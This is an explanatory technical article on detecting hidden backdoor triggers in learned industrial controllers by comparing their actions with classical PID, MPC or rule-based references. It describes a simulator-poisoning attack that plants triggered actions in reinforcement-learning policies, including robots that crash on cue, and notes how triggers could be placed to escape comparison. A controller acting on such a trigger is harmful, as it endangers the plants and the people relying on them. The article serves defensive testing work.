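# Testing Learned Plant Controllers for Hidden Triggers by Comparing Them with Classical Controllers

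## Background: plant controllers, hidden triggers and testing by comparison

Automatic controllers run water works, power stations and chemical works. They read sensors, compute a response and send commands to valves, pumps, fans or heaters, mostly without human involvement. For decades engineers wrote the logic in these controllers. Some operators now use learned controllers for part of the work. These are usually neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training and which nobody can check by reading them line by line. Such a network may contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that someone planted during training and that appears only in response to a particular pattern of readings, called the trigger. One way to look for a backdoor is to give the same readings to the learned controller and a classical one, then investigate any large differences that nobody can explain.

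### Classical control of a water tank

For example, a tank on a hill supplies a town with water, and a pump refills the tank. No one can predict exactly how much water the town will use. Engineers call the tank, pump and pipes the plant, meaning the physical process under control. The plant state is the set of values describing the plant at one moment that the controller can read, such as the water level, the outflow and perhaps the hour of the day. The action is the controller's output, here a pump speed between 0 and 100 per cent. The system forms a closed loop because the pump changes the water level, a sensor measures the new level, and the controller uses that measurement to compute the next action.

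The most common classical controller is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative. Its textbook formula is

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}$$

where $u$ is the action and $e$ is the error, the desired level minus the measured one. Suppose the desired level is 3 metres and the sensor reads 2.8, so that $e$ is 0.2. With $K_p$ at 100 per cent per metre, the proportional term contributes 20 per cent of pump speed. If the town happens to draw just as much as the pump delivers at 20 per cent, the level will stay 0.2 metres low for ever under this term alone. The integral term adds up the error over time and goes on growing while the gap lasts, which closes it. The derivative term depends on how fast the error changes. When the level climbs quickly towards 3 metres the term is negative, and it slows the pump before the water overshoots.

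Working controllers need a little more than this formula. The PID in *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) also has a derivative filter that keeps sensor noise from shaking the pump, a clip that keeps the command within the pump's limits, and anti-windup, which stops the integral from piling up while the pump is at a limit. These additions noticeably change the controller's behaviour. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) compared several controllers in simulation and found that a single anti-windup parameter improved a PID-family controller, though model-predictive control did better still.

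Model-predictive control, or MPC, uses a model of the plant to plan ahead. At every step it solves an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}}\ \sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ell(x_k,u_k)\quad\text{subject to}\quad x_{k+1}=f(x_k,u_k),\quad x_k\in X,\quad u_k\in U$$

Here $x_0$ is the plant state just measured, $f$ is the model that predicts the next state, $\ell$ is the cost of one step, and $X$ and $U$ are the permitted states and actions. For the tank, $f$ is a water balance (inflow minus outflow), $\ell$ might be the price of the electricity, and $X$ might limit the level to between 1 and 4 metres. The solution is a schedule of pump speeds, perhaps for the next day. The controller applies only the first speed, then measures the level and solves the problem again. Where electricity is cheap at night, MPC will fill the tank before morning, while a PID controller holds the level at 3 metres whatever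 the price, so two classical controllers can produce different actions even when both are working correctly.

Operator rules are simpler. For example, the second pump starts if the level falls below 1.5 metres, and both pumps stop if it rises above 3.8 metres. Plant staff may apply such rules by hand or program them into the plant's computer.

An engineer can trace any command from these controllers to a formula, a stated cost function or a written rule. Any of them could therefore serve as the reference controller, the classical controller that a tester compares with the learned one.

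### Controllers that come from training

A learned controller is a policy, a function $\pi$ that maps each plant state to an action. In reinforcement learning, a training program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts the network's weights to increase the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, slightly below 1, makes later rewards count less. For the tank, the reward could be minus the electricity bill, with a heavy penalty when the level leaves its limits. Early in training the actions are close to random, which no one would allow on a real water supply, so engineers usually train the policy in a simulator, a program that takes an action and returns the next plant state.

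Learned controllers are more attractive where many variables affect one another, as in data centre cooling, than for a single tank, which hardly needs one. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a cooling controller of this kind. The plant state consists of readings for the outside air, the supply air, the aisles between the server racks and the servers' power draw. The action is an airflow setpoint, which determines how fast the supply fans run. The building management system used to calculate that setpoint from a few inputs with simple logic. Meta's engineers built a physics-based simulator of the building, started it from historical observations, tried many actions from each, and trained the network on the state-action pairs that earned the best reward.

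In a pilot that began in 2021, the network set the airflow directly. Fan energy fell by 20 per cent on average and water use by 4 per cent, and temperatures stayed within specification. The company has since extended the approach to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, according to Meta's *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026), where "closed-loop" refers to a sealed coolant circuit rather than feedback control. To illustrate the change, the 2024 article also plots the network's airflow setpoint against the old system's for one week, which is the comparison a tester looking for a backdoor would start with.

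Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) warns that savings of this kind are hard to compare between sites. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization* (2025) calls policies trained in simulators hardly deployable in real data centres, but Meta's roll-out contradicts this for at least one large operator. The same paper notes that most data centres still run on PID controllers that staff tune by hand. Testers therefore often have a reference controller already on site.

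Learned controllers have since spread to heavier industry. Several now run the unit that removes acid gas at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025), the supplier, trained them in a simulator of the plant and reports initial reductions of 10 to 15 per cent in the use of steam and of amine, the chemical that absorbs the gas. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product for chemical dosing, pumping and aeration, and Amii's *From Research to Reality* reports that three water and wastewater plants in western Canada use RLCore's technology.

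### Backdoors and the poisoned simulator

Unlike an ordinary controller fault, which is accidental, a backdoor is planted by an attacker who chooses both what the controller will do and when. A tank controller with a backdoor might hold the level well for years, then run the pump at full speed as soon as the sensors report one unusual combination of level, outflow and hour. The trigger region is the set of plant states or sensor readings in which the backdoor acts.

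An attacker can insert a hidden trigger through the simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, called Daze, by someone who develops and releases a simulator for others to train in. The attacker controls superficial parts of the state information that the simulator returns and the results of some actions. The attacker does not know the victim's task and can neither read nor change the rewards, which the victim's own code often computes outside the simulator. Earlier backdoor attacks on reinforcement learning needed access to the rewards, and some needed access to the memory of the training machine.

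An attacker can leave the reward function alone because the victim computes each reward from what happens in the simulator. By controlling the consequences of actions, the attacker indirectly controls which actions are rewarded, so even a correct reward function will train the policy to behave wrongly. Rathbun and colleagues prove for a broad class of tasks that a policy which is optimal in the poisoned simulator achieves all of the attacker's goals, so longer or better training does not prevent the attack.

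The attacker has two aims, and the paper defines both exactly. Let $S$ be the set of normal states and let $\delta$ be the function that turns a normal state $s$ into a triggered one, $\delta(s)$. Let $a^+$ be the action the attacker wants, $\pi^+$ the poisoned policy and $\pi$ a policy from clean training. Attack success means making

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\lVert \pi^+(\delta(s)) - a^+\rVert_\infty\big]$$

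small, where the double bars stand for the largest difference on any one actuator. Attack stealth means making

$$\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\,\lvert V_{\pi^+}(s) - V_{\pi}(s)\rvert\,\big]$$

small, where $V(s)$ is the total reward that a policy can expect from state $s$ onward in the clean task. The paper adds a formal condition: the set of triggered states $S_\delta$ and the set of normal states must have no member in common, $S_\delta \cap S = \varnothing$.

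Stealth concerns performance in normal states, so an acceptance test that measures cost or comfort over a month of ordinary running will not reveal the backdoor. Replaying the plant's logs will not help either if the condition holds, since logs of normal operation contain no triggered states. (An attacker could drop the condition and pick a rare but possible state, at the risk that the backdoor goes off by accident.) Success ties the policy to one fixed action whatever the plant needs. If that action is full pump speed, a reference controller would agree with it when the tank is nearly empty, but would stop the pump when the tank is nearly full, a difference of almost the whole range of the actuator. A tester should therefore add the same suspicious pattern to several different plant states.

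Rathbun and colleagues tested the attack on tasks with continuous actions, which most resemble pump speeds and valve positions. The trigger appeared in 1 per cent of training steps. They counted the attack as successful when every component of the action came within 0.2 of the attacker's choice, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table gives averages over five training runs in simulation.

| Task | Attack success | Return, poisoned policy | Return, clean policy |
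|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (running body) | 92.4% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
| Hopper (one-legged body) | 94.1% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher (jointed arm) | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection (wheeled robot at a crossing) | 92.3% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter (robot carrying a ball on a plate) | 93.2% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

When the trigger is absent, a poisoned policy is hard to detect from its return, the total reward it earns. On Half Cheetah the poisoned policy earns about 6 per cent less than a clean one, but clean policies differ by nearly as much from one training run to the next. On Waiter the loss is about 11 per cent, which someone with a set of clean policies for comparison might notice, but the owner of a single controller has no such set. In four Atari video games, where the actions are discrete, success rates ranged from 97.6 to 99.9 per cent with the trigger in only 0.3 per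 cent of steps.

The team then moved the policies for the two robot tasks onto real machines with depth cameras. Without the trigger, the wheeled robot waited for another robot to clear the crossing. With the trigger object in view, it accelerated and crashed, and the ball-carrying robot turned sharply left and dropped the ball. The evidence consists of example runs, videos and the velocities recorded in a few of the runs. It shows that a backdoor can still work after the move from simulator to hardware, but it is too limited to give a success rate.

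None of these tasks is an industrial plant. The three simulated bodies are the closest, since their policies read a list of numbers and return continuous commands, but their trigger was an artificial flag added to the end of the list. It is still unknown whether an attacker would do as well with a pattern hidden in ordinary level and flow readings. An operator who downloads a simulator from a stranger is also more exposed to the risk the paper describes than Meta and Yokogawa, which built their own.

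Rathbun and colleagues say that existing defences do not fit this attack well, partly because they need clean training data as a baseline and here the training environment is corrupt. A classical controller, such as the PID formula or the operators' rules, can supply a baseline that does not depend on the suspect simulator, provided that the engineers did not tune it there.

### Differential testing and the oracle problem

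Software testers have long searched for faults by comparing two systems. McKeeman (1998), in *Differential Testing for Software*, described the method from experience at the computer maker Digital, where engineers used it to test C compilers, which translate C source code into machine instructions. A generator writes random test programs. Several compilers translate the same program, and the tester runs the compiled versions. If one version prints a different number, or a compiler crashes or never finishes, the tester may have found a fault. Nobody has to work out beforehand what the program should print, which would be tedious for 500 lines of random arithmetic.

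Comparing a learned controller with a classical one avoids part of the test oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that tells correct behaviour of a system from incorrect behaviour. The problem is that most systems have no such procedure available, so a person must judge each result. This problem is severe for plant controllers. An overflowing tank is plainly wrong, much as a crash is for a compiler, but no table gives the correct pump speed when the level is 2.71 metres, demand is rising and an hour of cheap electricity remains. A second controller provides an output to compare against, though that output is not necessarily correct.

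A disagreement between two systems is only a reason to investigate. Most of the bugs McKeeman reports were in the compilers used for comparison rather than in Digital's own. Two different results can also both be correct, because the C standard leaves some choices to the compiler writer. Agreement proves little as well, since two systems may share a mistake.

Differential testing carries over to neural networks because it needs only inputs and outputs. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, point out that every method of testing a policy depends on some oracle, and name differential testing as one way to get one. Randomness in training complicates the comparison but does not rule it out. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues, in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*,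 ran five implementations of one training algorithm on 56 games and used statistics over repeated runs to separate real differences from chance. Three implementations beat human players in half of their trials, and the other two in fewer than 15 per cent. However, they compared the scores of training software, whereas a search for backdoors has to compare actions state by state.

McKeeman could run millions of tests because usable compilers almost always agree, so each difference deserves a look. But operators install a learned controller because it acts differently from the old one, so even a perfectly sound one will often disagree with it. Testing controllers therefore requires a step that compiler testing hardly needed, in which the tester sorts the differences by whether anyone can justify them.

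1. Choose a reference controller for the plant and arrange for both controllers to receive the same plant state and to command the same actuators.
2. Choose the plant states to test, including combinations of readings that normal operation never produces.
3. Feed each state to both controllers and record the divergence, which is the difference between their actions as a share of the actuator's range. If the pump can run from 0 to 100 per cent and the controllers command 90 and 30, the divergence is 0.6.
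4. Check every large divergence against the known legitimate reasons for it, such as a saving that a simulated run of the plant confirms. What remains is unexplained divergence.
5. Group neighbouring states with unexplained divergence into candidate regions, and investigate each as a possible trigger region.

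## Setting up the comparison: the reference controller and the measure of divergence

### Which controller to compare with

The easiest reference to obtain is usually the PID loop that ran the plant before the learned controller took over. It is already on site, and the operators know how the plant behaves under it. But it responds only to its one target, so the output of the tank's PID controller will differ every night from that of a learned controller that uses cheap electricity. Its tuning also depends partly on the technician's judgment. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026), a review of heating, ventilation and air conditioning, describes technicians who raise the gain until the loop oscillates and then reduce it to about half. Another technician might have chosen different gains, so a tester should copy the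 gains from the plant and not from a textbook.

A model-predictive controller (MPC) plans ahead, so it will reproduce many of the learned controller's legitimate choices, which leaves fewer differences to explain. However, *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), a trial that ran one controller of each kind for a month in an occupied house in Indiana, notes that MPC often needs substantial engineering effort. For a building, it requires a calibrated thermal model, weather forecasts, price signals and a set of constraints, according to Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues. An error in any of these makes the reference controller wrong too.

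Operator rules are the easiest to read and check, but they are coarse. One ventilation rule in the same review holds a damper 45 per cent open while carbon dioxide is at or below 750 parts per million, 70 per cent open up to 900, and fully open above that. A learned controller that opens the damper smoothly might have it 85 per cent open at around 900 parts per million. It would then differ from the rule by 0.15 of the damper's range just below and just above that threshold, even though it is doing the same job.

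A tester can also use several references at once and measure the learned controller's divergence from the nearest one. Suppose that at two in the morning the PID loop commands 20 per cent pump speed, an MPC controller 80 per cent and the learned controller 75 per cent. The learned controller's divergence is 0.55 from the PID loop but only 0.05 from the MPC controller, the nearest reference. The likely reason for its high pump speed is cheap electricity at that hour, which the MPC controller takes into account.

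Each extra reference also widens the range of commands an attacker can use without being detected. If three references command 0, 50 and 100 per cent, every pump speed is within 0.25 of the nearest one, and the test can no longer find anything. Two references that are both defensible in the current state are more useful than five that together cover the whole range. The tester should also record the divergence from each reference, because the minimum alone does not show which reference was closest.

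### Keeping the reference independent

The reference must not come from the supplier of the learned controller, and it must not depend on a simulator that may be poisoned. The danger is greatest with MPC, which needs a model $f$ of the plant, because an engineer may take $f$ from the simulator in which the network trained. An MPC controller searches for the best actions in its model, and in a poisoned model those actions serve the attacker, as Rathbun and colleagues proved for learned policies. With a long enough planning horizon, the MPC controller will therefore tend towards the attacker's action in the triggered states. The two controllers then agree in those states, and the comparison misses the trigger. PID gains tuned in the same simulator carry less risk, since three numbers are too few to encode a hidden trigger, although the gains may not suit the real plant.

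If the supplier's software filters the sensor readings before either controller receives them, a trigger in the filter could give both controllers false readings. The reference controller should therefore read the raw signals through code that the plant's own engineers wrote.

Two programs written by different people may still not fail independently. The best-known evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter takes the majority result. The method should be highly reliable if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

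Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program read radar echoes, checked fifteen geometric conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random acceptance tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 versions on one million random cases and compared 241 results per case with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

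Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right in 99 per cent of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, whereas independent failures at the programs' individual rates would have produced only about 127 such cases. The difference is 100.51 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level.

| Versions failing on the same case | Number of cases |
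|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

The shared faults came from the difficulty of the problem. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, but rounding makes this false in borderline cases. More than one forgot, when checking whether three points lie on a line, that the angle between them can be zero as well as 180 degrees. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs, and every common fault found in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both universities. Knight and Leveson limit the conclusion to their own application, and the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics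 had misstated what they did.

A backdoor is deliberate, and a PID loop that the plant's engineers wrote years earlier has no reason to contain the attacker's chosen action. The experiment matters here because its 1,255 cases show that two versions can agree on a wrong output. A tester therefore can't safely count an output as correct whenever both versions produce it, as some advocates of dual programming had proposed to make testing easier. Controllers also have hard cases in common. If a level sensor freezes at 2.8 metres, for example, both controllers may keep pumping into a full tank without diverging. An attacker who knows the reference could place the trigger in such a state on purpose.

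The question has come up again because language models write programs so easily. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with many implementations of one specification. A tester could have a model write three reference controllers in an afternoon. Three programs from one model are less likely to be independent than programs by 27 students, and even the students' programs failed together ten times as often as independent programs would have.

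### Making the outputs comparable

The two controllers rarely read the same signals. A network for a cooling system may take in dozens of readings, while the PID loop takes one. The tester therefore stores the complete plant state and passes each controller the part it reads. When the tester changes only a signal that the PID loop does not read, the reference action stays the same, so any change in the divergence comes from the learned controller.

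Units need care because networks usually work with rescaled numbers. If a network's output runs from −1 to 1 and the pump's speed from 0 to 100 per cent, an output of 0.2 means 60 per cent. A mistake in this conversion is easy to notice because it typically causes a divergence in nearly every state.

The controllers also update at different rates. A PID loop may compute a new command every second, and a learned supervisory controller only every few minutes. If the tester compares them every second, the learned controller's old action will seem to diverge whenever conditions change. It is fairer to compare them only when the learned controller issues a new action.

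Both outputs should then pass through the same limits. A PID formula can produce 140 per cent, which the pump executes as 100. If the learned controller commands 100, the real difference is zero, not 40 percentage points. A protective layer between the network and the plant complicates the comparison. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues observe that a learned controller seldom replaces the old one completely, and give the example of a low-level controller that adapts the network's actions to the limits of a storage system. A tester should record the action before such a layer, to reveal a backdoor even if the layer would block the command today, and after it, to see what would reach the plant.

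The hardest mismatch is in the level at which each controller acts. According to the same review, a learned controller may output the gains of an existing PID loop, an actuator command, a reference trajectory for the loop to follow, or a setpoint. *Reinforcement Learning for Building Control* compared learned controllers that choose setpoints with ones that drive the actuators directly, and used a PI loop (PID without the derivative term) as the baseline, so a tester may meet either design. MPC often raises the same problem, because most industrial MPC works through an underlying PID loop, as *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024) points out.

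The size of a divergence depends on where the tester measures it. Suppose the learned controller outputs a setpoint of 3.1 metres and the reference outputs 3.0, on a tank whose setpoint can lie anywhere from 1 to 4 metres. As a share of the setpoint's range, the difference is 0.1 divided by 3, or about 0.03. The PID loop underneath, with a proportional gain of 100 per cent per metre, turns the same difference into 10 per cent of full pump speed, or 0.10. The integral term enlarges it further if the difference lasts. Both figures are correct, but the tester has to choose one point of measurement and use it throughout. If one controller outputs setpoints and the other outputs actuator commands, the tester can run the setpoint through the plant's own PID loop and compare the resulting commands. The same method works for a network that adjusts gains.

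### Controllers that remember

A classical controller's action often depends on more than the current reading. Take a PI loop with a proportional gain of 0.5 and an integral gain of 0.02 per second, whose output runs from 0 to 1:

$$u(t) = 0.5\,e(t) + 0.02\int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

With an error of 1 and an empty integrator, the output is 0.5. If the error stays at 1 for 20 seconds, the integral term grows to 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 and the output to 0.9. The reading is the same at both moments, but the reference action is different. A learned controller that commands 0.6 diverges by 0.1 from the first reference action and by 0.3 from the second. With a threshold of 0.2, the tester's verdict would depend on an unrecorded integrator value.

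The solution is to include the reference controller's memory in the test input. Every test case then has to specify both the plant state $s$ and the memory contents $m$, and the reference action is $\rho(s,m)$. For states from the plant's logs, the tester can feed the reference the readings that led up to that moment, which brings the integrator to the value it would have had in service. Invented states have no history, so the tester has to supply one.

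The incremental form of the PID formula offers a shortcut. It computes only the change in the action since the previous step, so the actuator's position carries the integral, as Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues explain. For the loop above, with a step of one second,

$$\Delta u_k = 0.5\,(e_k - e_{k-1}) + 0.02\,e_k$$

If the actuator is at 0.9 and the error is still 1, the next command is 0.92. The tester needs only the actuator's position and the last two errors, which plant logs often contain.

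If the tester uses a range of integrator values, it should be the range that the plant's logs show for similar conditions. If the tester instead tried every possible value and took the closest reference action, the smallest divergence would always be zero, because the loop above can produce any output from 0 to 1 at an error of 1, depending on its history.

A faithful replay can also reproduce the reference controller's faults. In a simulation by the same reviewers, a heating loop stayed active overnight while the plant was off. Its integrator grew for eight hours, and after the restart the room overshot its target by more than 6 degrees. With anti-windup, the overshoot was under half a degree. A learned controller that restarts the building sensibly would diverge strongly from the loop without anti-windup because of the fault in that reference.

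A rule-based controller's output can depend on earlier readings as well as the current one. A thermostat with a band between its switching points keeps its last output while the temperature is inside the band, so the same reading can occur with the heating on or off. The learned controller's output may also depend on earlier readings, either because it receives the last few together or because it is a recurrent network, which carries internal values from one step to the next. The tester therefore needs to give both controllers the same history before comparing them.

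### The scaled action gap

The basic measure of divergence compares the two actions in one state. Let $\pi_i(s)$ be the learned controller's command to actuator $i$, $\rho_i(s,m)$ the reference command, and $u_i^{\min}$ and $u_i^{\max}$ the ends of that actuator's range. The scaled action gap is

$$d(s,m) = \max_i \frac{\lvert \pi_i(s) - \rho_i(s,m)\rvert}{u_i^{\max} - u_i^{\min}}$$

Suppose the two controllers set a pump at 70 and 60 per cent, and a chlorine doser with a range of 0 to 5 litres per hour at 3.5 and 1.5. The pump contributes 0.1 and the doser 0.4, so the gap is 0.4, the larger of the two. Dividing by the range lets the tester compare litres per hour with per cent. Taking the maximum ensures that a large difference in one actuator is not hidden by averaging. If a backdoor moves one of a plant's twenty actuators across its entire range and the other nineteen match, the average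 gap is only 0.05, but the maximum is 1.

*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* applies a measure of this type to whole runs, reporting the largest normalised discrepancy between each network and its textbook PID over all gain settings and scenarios. The ideal figure was zero because the networks were supposed to reproduce the PID formula, but a learned controller in a plant has no such target.

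Measuring the gap as a fraction of an actuator's full range can make an unusual command look small. A valve may be able to travel from 0 to 100 per cent but normally stay between 40 and 50. A move to 60 would be very unusual for that valve, yet the gap would be only 0.1 or 0.2. Setting a separate threshold for each actuator solves this problem and, unlike using a narrower range, keeps the numbers comparable between plants.

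### Policies that act at random

Many reinforcement learning methods train a stochastic policy, which produces a probability distribution over actions and samples one. In service, operators often turn off the sampling and use the mean. In that case, the tester should do the same, so that the test covers the controller that will actually run.

If the deployed policy still samples its actions at random, comparing only its mean action with the reference can miss large differences. A policy that runs the pump at 0 per cent half the time and at 100 per cent the other half has a mean of 50. If the reference is also 50, the gap between the means is zero, although every action is off by half the pump's range. Statistical distances between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, are no better. *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (Qin, Hashemi and colleagues,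 2023) gives the example of two systems whose outputs are constant and differ by a tiny amount, for which this divergence is infinite. The same problem normally arises here, because a classical controller always returns the same action for the same state and memory. Any policy that spreads its actions over a continuous range has an infinite divergence from such a reference, however narrow the spread.

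Qin and colleagues propose to look at the distribution of the distance instead. Applied to one plant state, the requirement is

$$P\big(d \le \varepsilon\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

that is, the gap stays within $\varepsilon$ except with a small probability $\alpha$. The tester draws many actions in the same state, computes the gap for each and looks at the upper end. The number of draws matters. If a backdoor acts on only 1 per cent of the draws, 100 draws will miss it with a probability of 37 per cent and 300 draws with a probability of 5 per cent.

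### Comparing short trajectories

A tester can learn little about timing from a single pair of actions. If both controllers raise the pump from 0 to 80 per cent but the learned one does so 20 seconds later, the scaled action gap is 0.8 for those 20 seconds, although the town's water supply is no different. For such cases the tester needs a measure that covers a period of time.

Engineers who work on cyber-physical systems, meaning physical processes under the control of software, have a suitable one. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014), in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems*, wanted to know whether a finished product behaves like the model from which engineers built it. They give both systems the same input and starting conditions and record the outputs $y$ and $y'$ up to a time $T$. The two records are $(\tau,\varepsilon)$-close if for every sample $y(t)$ there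 is a sample $y'(s)$ with

$$\lvert t-s\rvert < \tau \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert y(t)-y'(s)\rVert < \varepsilon$$

and if the same holds with the roles of $y$ and $y'$ exchanged. In words, each record has to come within $\varepsilon$ of every value in the other, at most $\tau$ too early or too late. With $\tau$ at 30 seconds and $\varepsilon$ at 0.05, the two pump starts are close.

Two records that are close for one pair $(\tau,\varepsilon)$ are also close for any larger pair. A tester can therefore fix $\tau$ and find the smallest $\varepsilon$ by bisection, which turns a yes-or-no test into a measurement. The method treats both systems as black boxes. It also covers behaviour that no specification mentions, which is why Abbas and colleagues prefer it to checking the product against its requirements alone. The same argument applies to backdoors, since nobody writes requirements for patterns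 of readings they don't expect. However, *conformance* has a stricter meaning in their setting, because a product ought to match its model.

The definition has a loophole. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, point out that it does not preserve the order of events. Suppose the reference starts the pump once, at noon, and $\tau$ is 30 seconds. A learned controller could switch the pump on and off every few seconds for almost a minute around noon. Each "on" and each "off" would still find a partner in the reference record within 30 seconds, so the two count as close while the pump wears itself out. The Skorokhod metric closes this gap. It stretches and compresses the time axis of one record with a function $r$ that never runs backwards, and takes the best fit:

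$$D(x,y) = \inf_r\ \max\Big(\sup_t \lvert r(t)-t\rvert,\ \ \sup_t \lvert x(r(t)) - y(t)\rvert\Big)$$

Stretching cannot turn one start into ten, so the distance is large. The formula takes the larger of a time and a value, so the tester must first decide how many seconds of delay count as much as, say, a tenth of the actuator's range.

The tester also has to decide what to record. One option is to feed both controllers the same stored sequence of readings and compare their actions, without letting either control the plant. The other is to run a pair of rollouts, in which each controller runs its own copy of a simulated plant from the same starting state, and compare the levels and temperatures as well. The costs of the two rollouts matter later, when the tester asks whether a divergence has a good reason. Rollouts show the consequences of a disagreement, but after the first one the controllers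 are responding to different plant states, so later differences in their actions are harder to interpret. The numerical method can also affect the results. In one case study, Deshmukh and colleagues found that two models that differed only in their equation solver could drift apart far enough to violate a requirement on settling time. Both rollouts should use the same solver, in a simulator that the suspected supplier did not provide.

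### Harmless gaps and hidden ones

The scaled action gap exaggerates differences on slow equipment. Suppose a large valve takes ten minutes to travel from closed to open and is now at 30 per cent. The learned controller commands 100 per cent and the reference commands 40, a gap of 0.6. Both commands open the valve at the same speed, so the plant behaves identically under either for the first minute. If the learned controller's command drops back to 40 per cent within that minute, the gap has no effect on the plant. A rollout that models the valve's travel time will show this.

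The opposite error, missing a harmful difference, is more dangerous. Suppose a backdoor adds 3 per cent to the pump speed while some pattern lasts. The gap is 0.03 at every step, well below any practical threshold. If the pump delivers 400 cubic metres an hour at full speed into a tank with a base of 200 square metres, the extra 12 cubic metres an hour raise the level by 6 centimetres an hour. A tank that started at 3 metres reaches its limit of 4 metres in about 17 hours. Here too, a rollout can detect the problem that a single-step comparison misses, provided it runs long enough.

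A small action gap does not guarantee a small difference in the plant. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) studied controllers that learn to copy an expert. It proved that in some control problems with smooth and stable behaviour, the error during operation, relative to the error on the expert's data, grows exponentially with the length of the run. For discrete actions the growth is at most polynomial. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) takes this result as definitive evidence that changing the learning procedure alone cannot avoid the problem. These are worst cases, and many plants, such as heavy buildings, tolerate small errors, but a tester cannot assume this without running a rollout.

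Some triggers escape both measures because they consist of a sequence. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a defence against backdoors in reinforcement learning, distinguishes instant triggers, which appear in a single step, from sequential ones. In one of its tests, the policy misbehaved only after a small patch had moved through the four corners of a game screen over four steps. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes triggers of this kind that stay dormant under standard evaluation until an opponent makes a particular series of moves. In a water works, the equivalent might be a level reading that alternates between 2.1 and 2.3 metres four times in a row, though neither value is unusual on its own.

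Whether such a trigger is possible depends on the network's memory. A network that receives only the current reading and retains nothing cannot respond to a sequence, unless one of its inputs summarises the past. If a network receives the last four readings together, the tester should treat all four as one plant state and vary them jointly. A recurrent network has no fixed limit on how long a sequence it can respond to, so a test with ten-step sequences would miss a trigger that requires eleven steps. The tester therefore needs to learn from the design documents or the network file how far back readings can affect the controller's output.

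### Setting the threshold

A tester has to decide how large a divergence must be to deserve attention. Even a sound learned controller diverges from the reference controller, so the natural basis for the threshold is the divergence seen in ordinary operation. The tester gives both controllers the same plant states from trusted operating data, meaning logs from a period when there is good reason to think that no trigger occurred, and measures the divergence at each state. The tester then sets the threshold at a high quantile of these divergences, such as the value that 99 per cent of them stay below.

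Qin and colleagues give an exact rule, which they take from a statistical method called conformal prediction. With $k$ divergences in ascending order and a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the divergence with the rank

$$p = \lceil (k+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For 999 divergences and a rate of 1 per cent, $p$ is 990, so nine of the values lie above the threshold. A new divergence from the same source will then exceed it with a probability of at most 1 per cent, whatever the shape of the distribution. With only 50 divergences the formula asks for number 51, which does not exist. At least 99 are necessary for a rate of 1 per cent, and 999 for a rate of 0.1 per cent.

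More data makes the threshold more precise. In a simulated car experiment with a rate of 5 per cent, the rule gave a threshold of 0.78 from 50 runs, which let through 98.7 per cent of new runs. With 3,000 runs, the threshold was 0.71 and let through 95.2 per cent, close to the guaranteed 95 per cent.

The guarantee assumes that the data points are independent, and plant logs violate this badly. A thousand readings from one quiet night are close to a single observation. Readings taken hours apart, over all seasons, are better. Logs from before the learned controller was installed are the safest, but the old PID loop always kept the tank at 3 metres, so they contain few of the states in which the new controller operates at night. Yu and colleagues, who set their thresholds at the 95th percentile of clean runs, likewise warn that new conditions may require a fresh calibration.

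Setting the threshold at a high quantile of the logged divergences is safer than setting it at the largest one. If the trigger occurred once in the trusted period, the largest divergence would come from the attack, and a threshold at that level would miss every repetition. One such value among a thousand hardly changes the 99th percentile.

A lower threshold gives engineers more alarms to review. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, up to about 1,000 of 100,000 ordinary plant states will exceed the threshold by chance. Reviewing 1,000 alarms at ten minutes each would take an engineer about 167 hours. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the figure falls to about 17 hours. States outside normal operation will produce more alarms, because the guarantee does not cover them.

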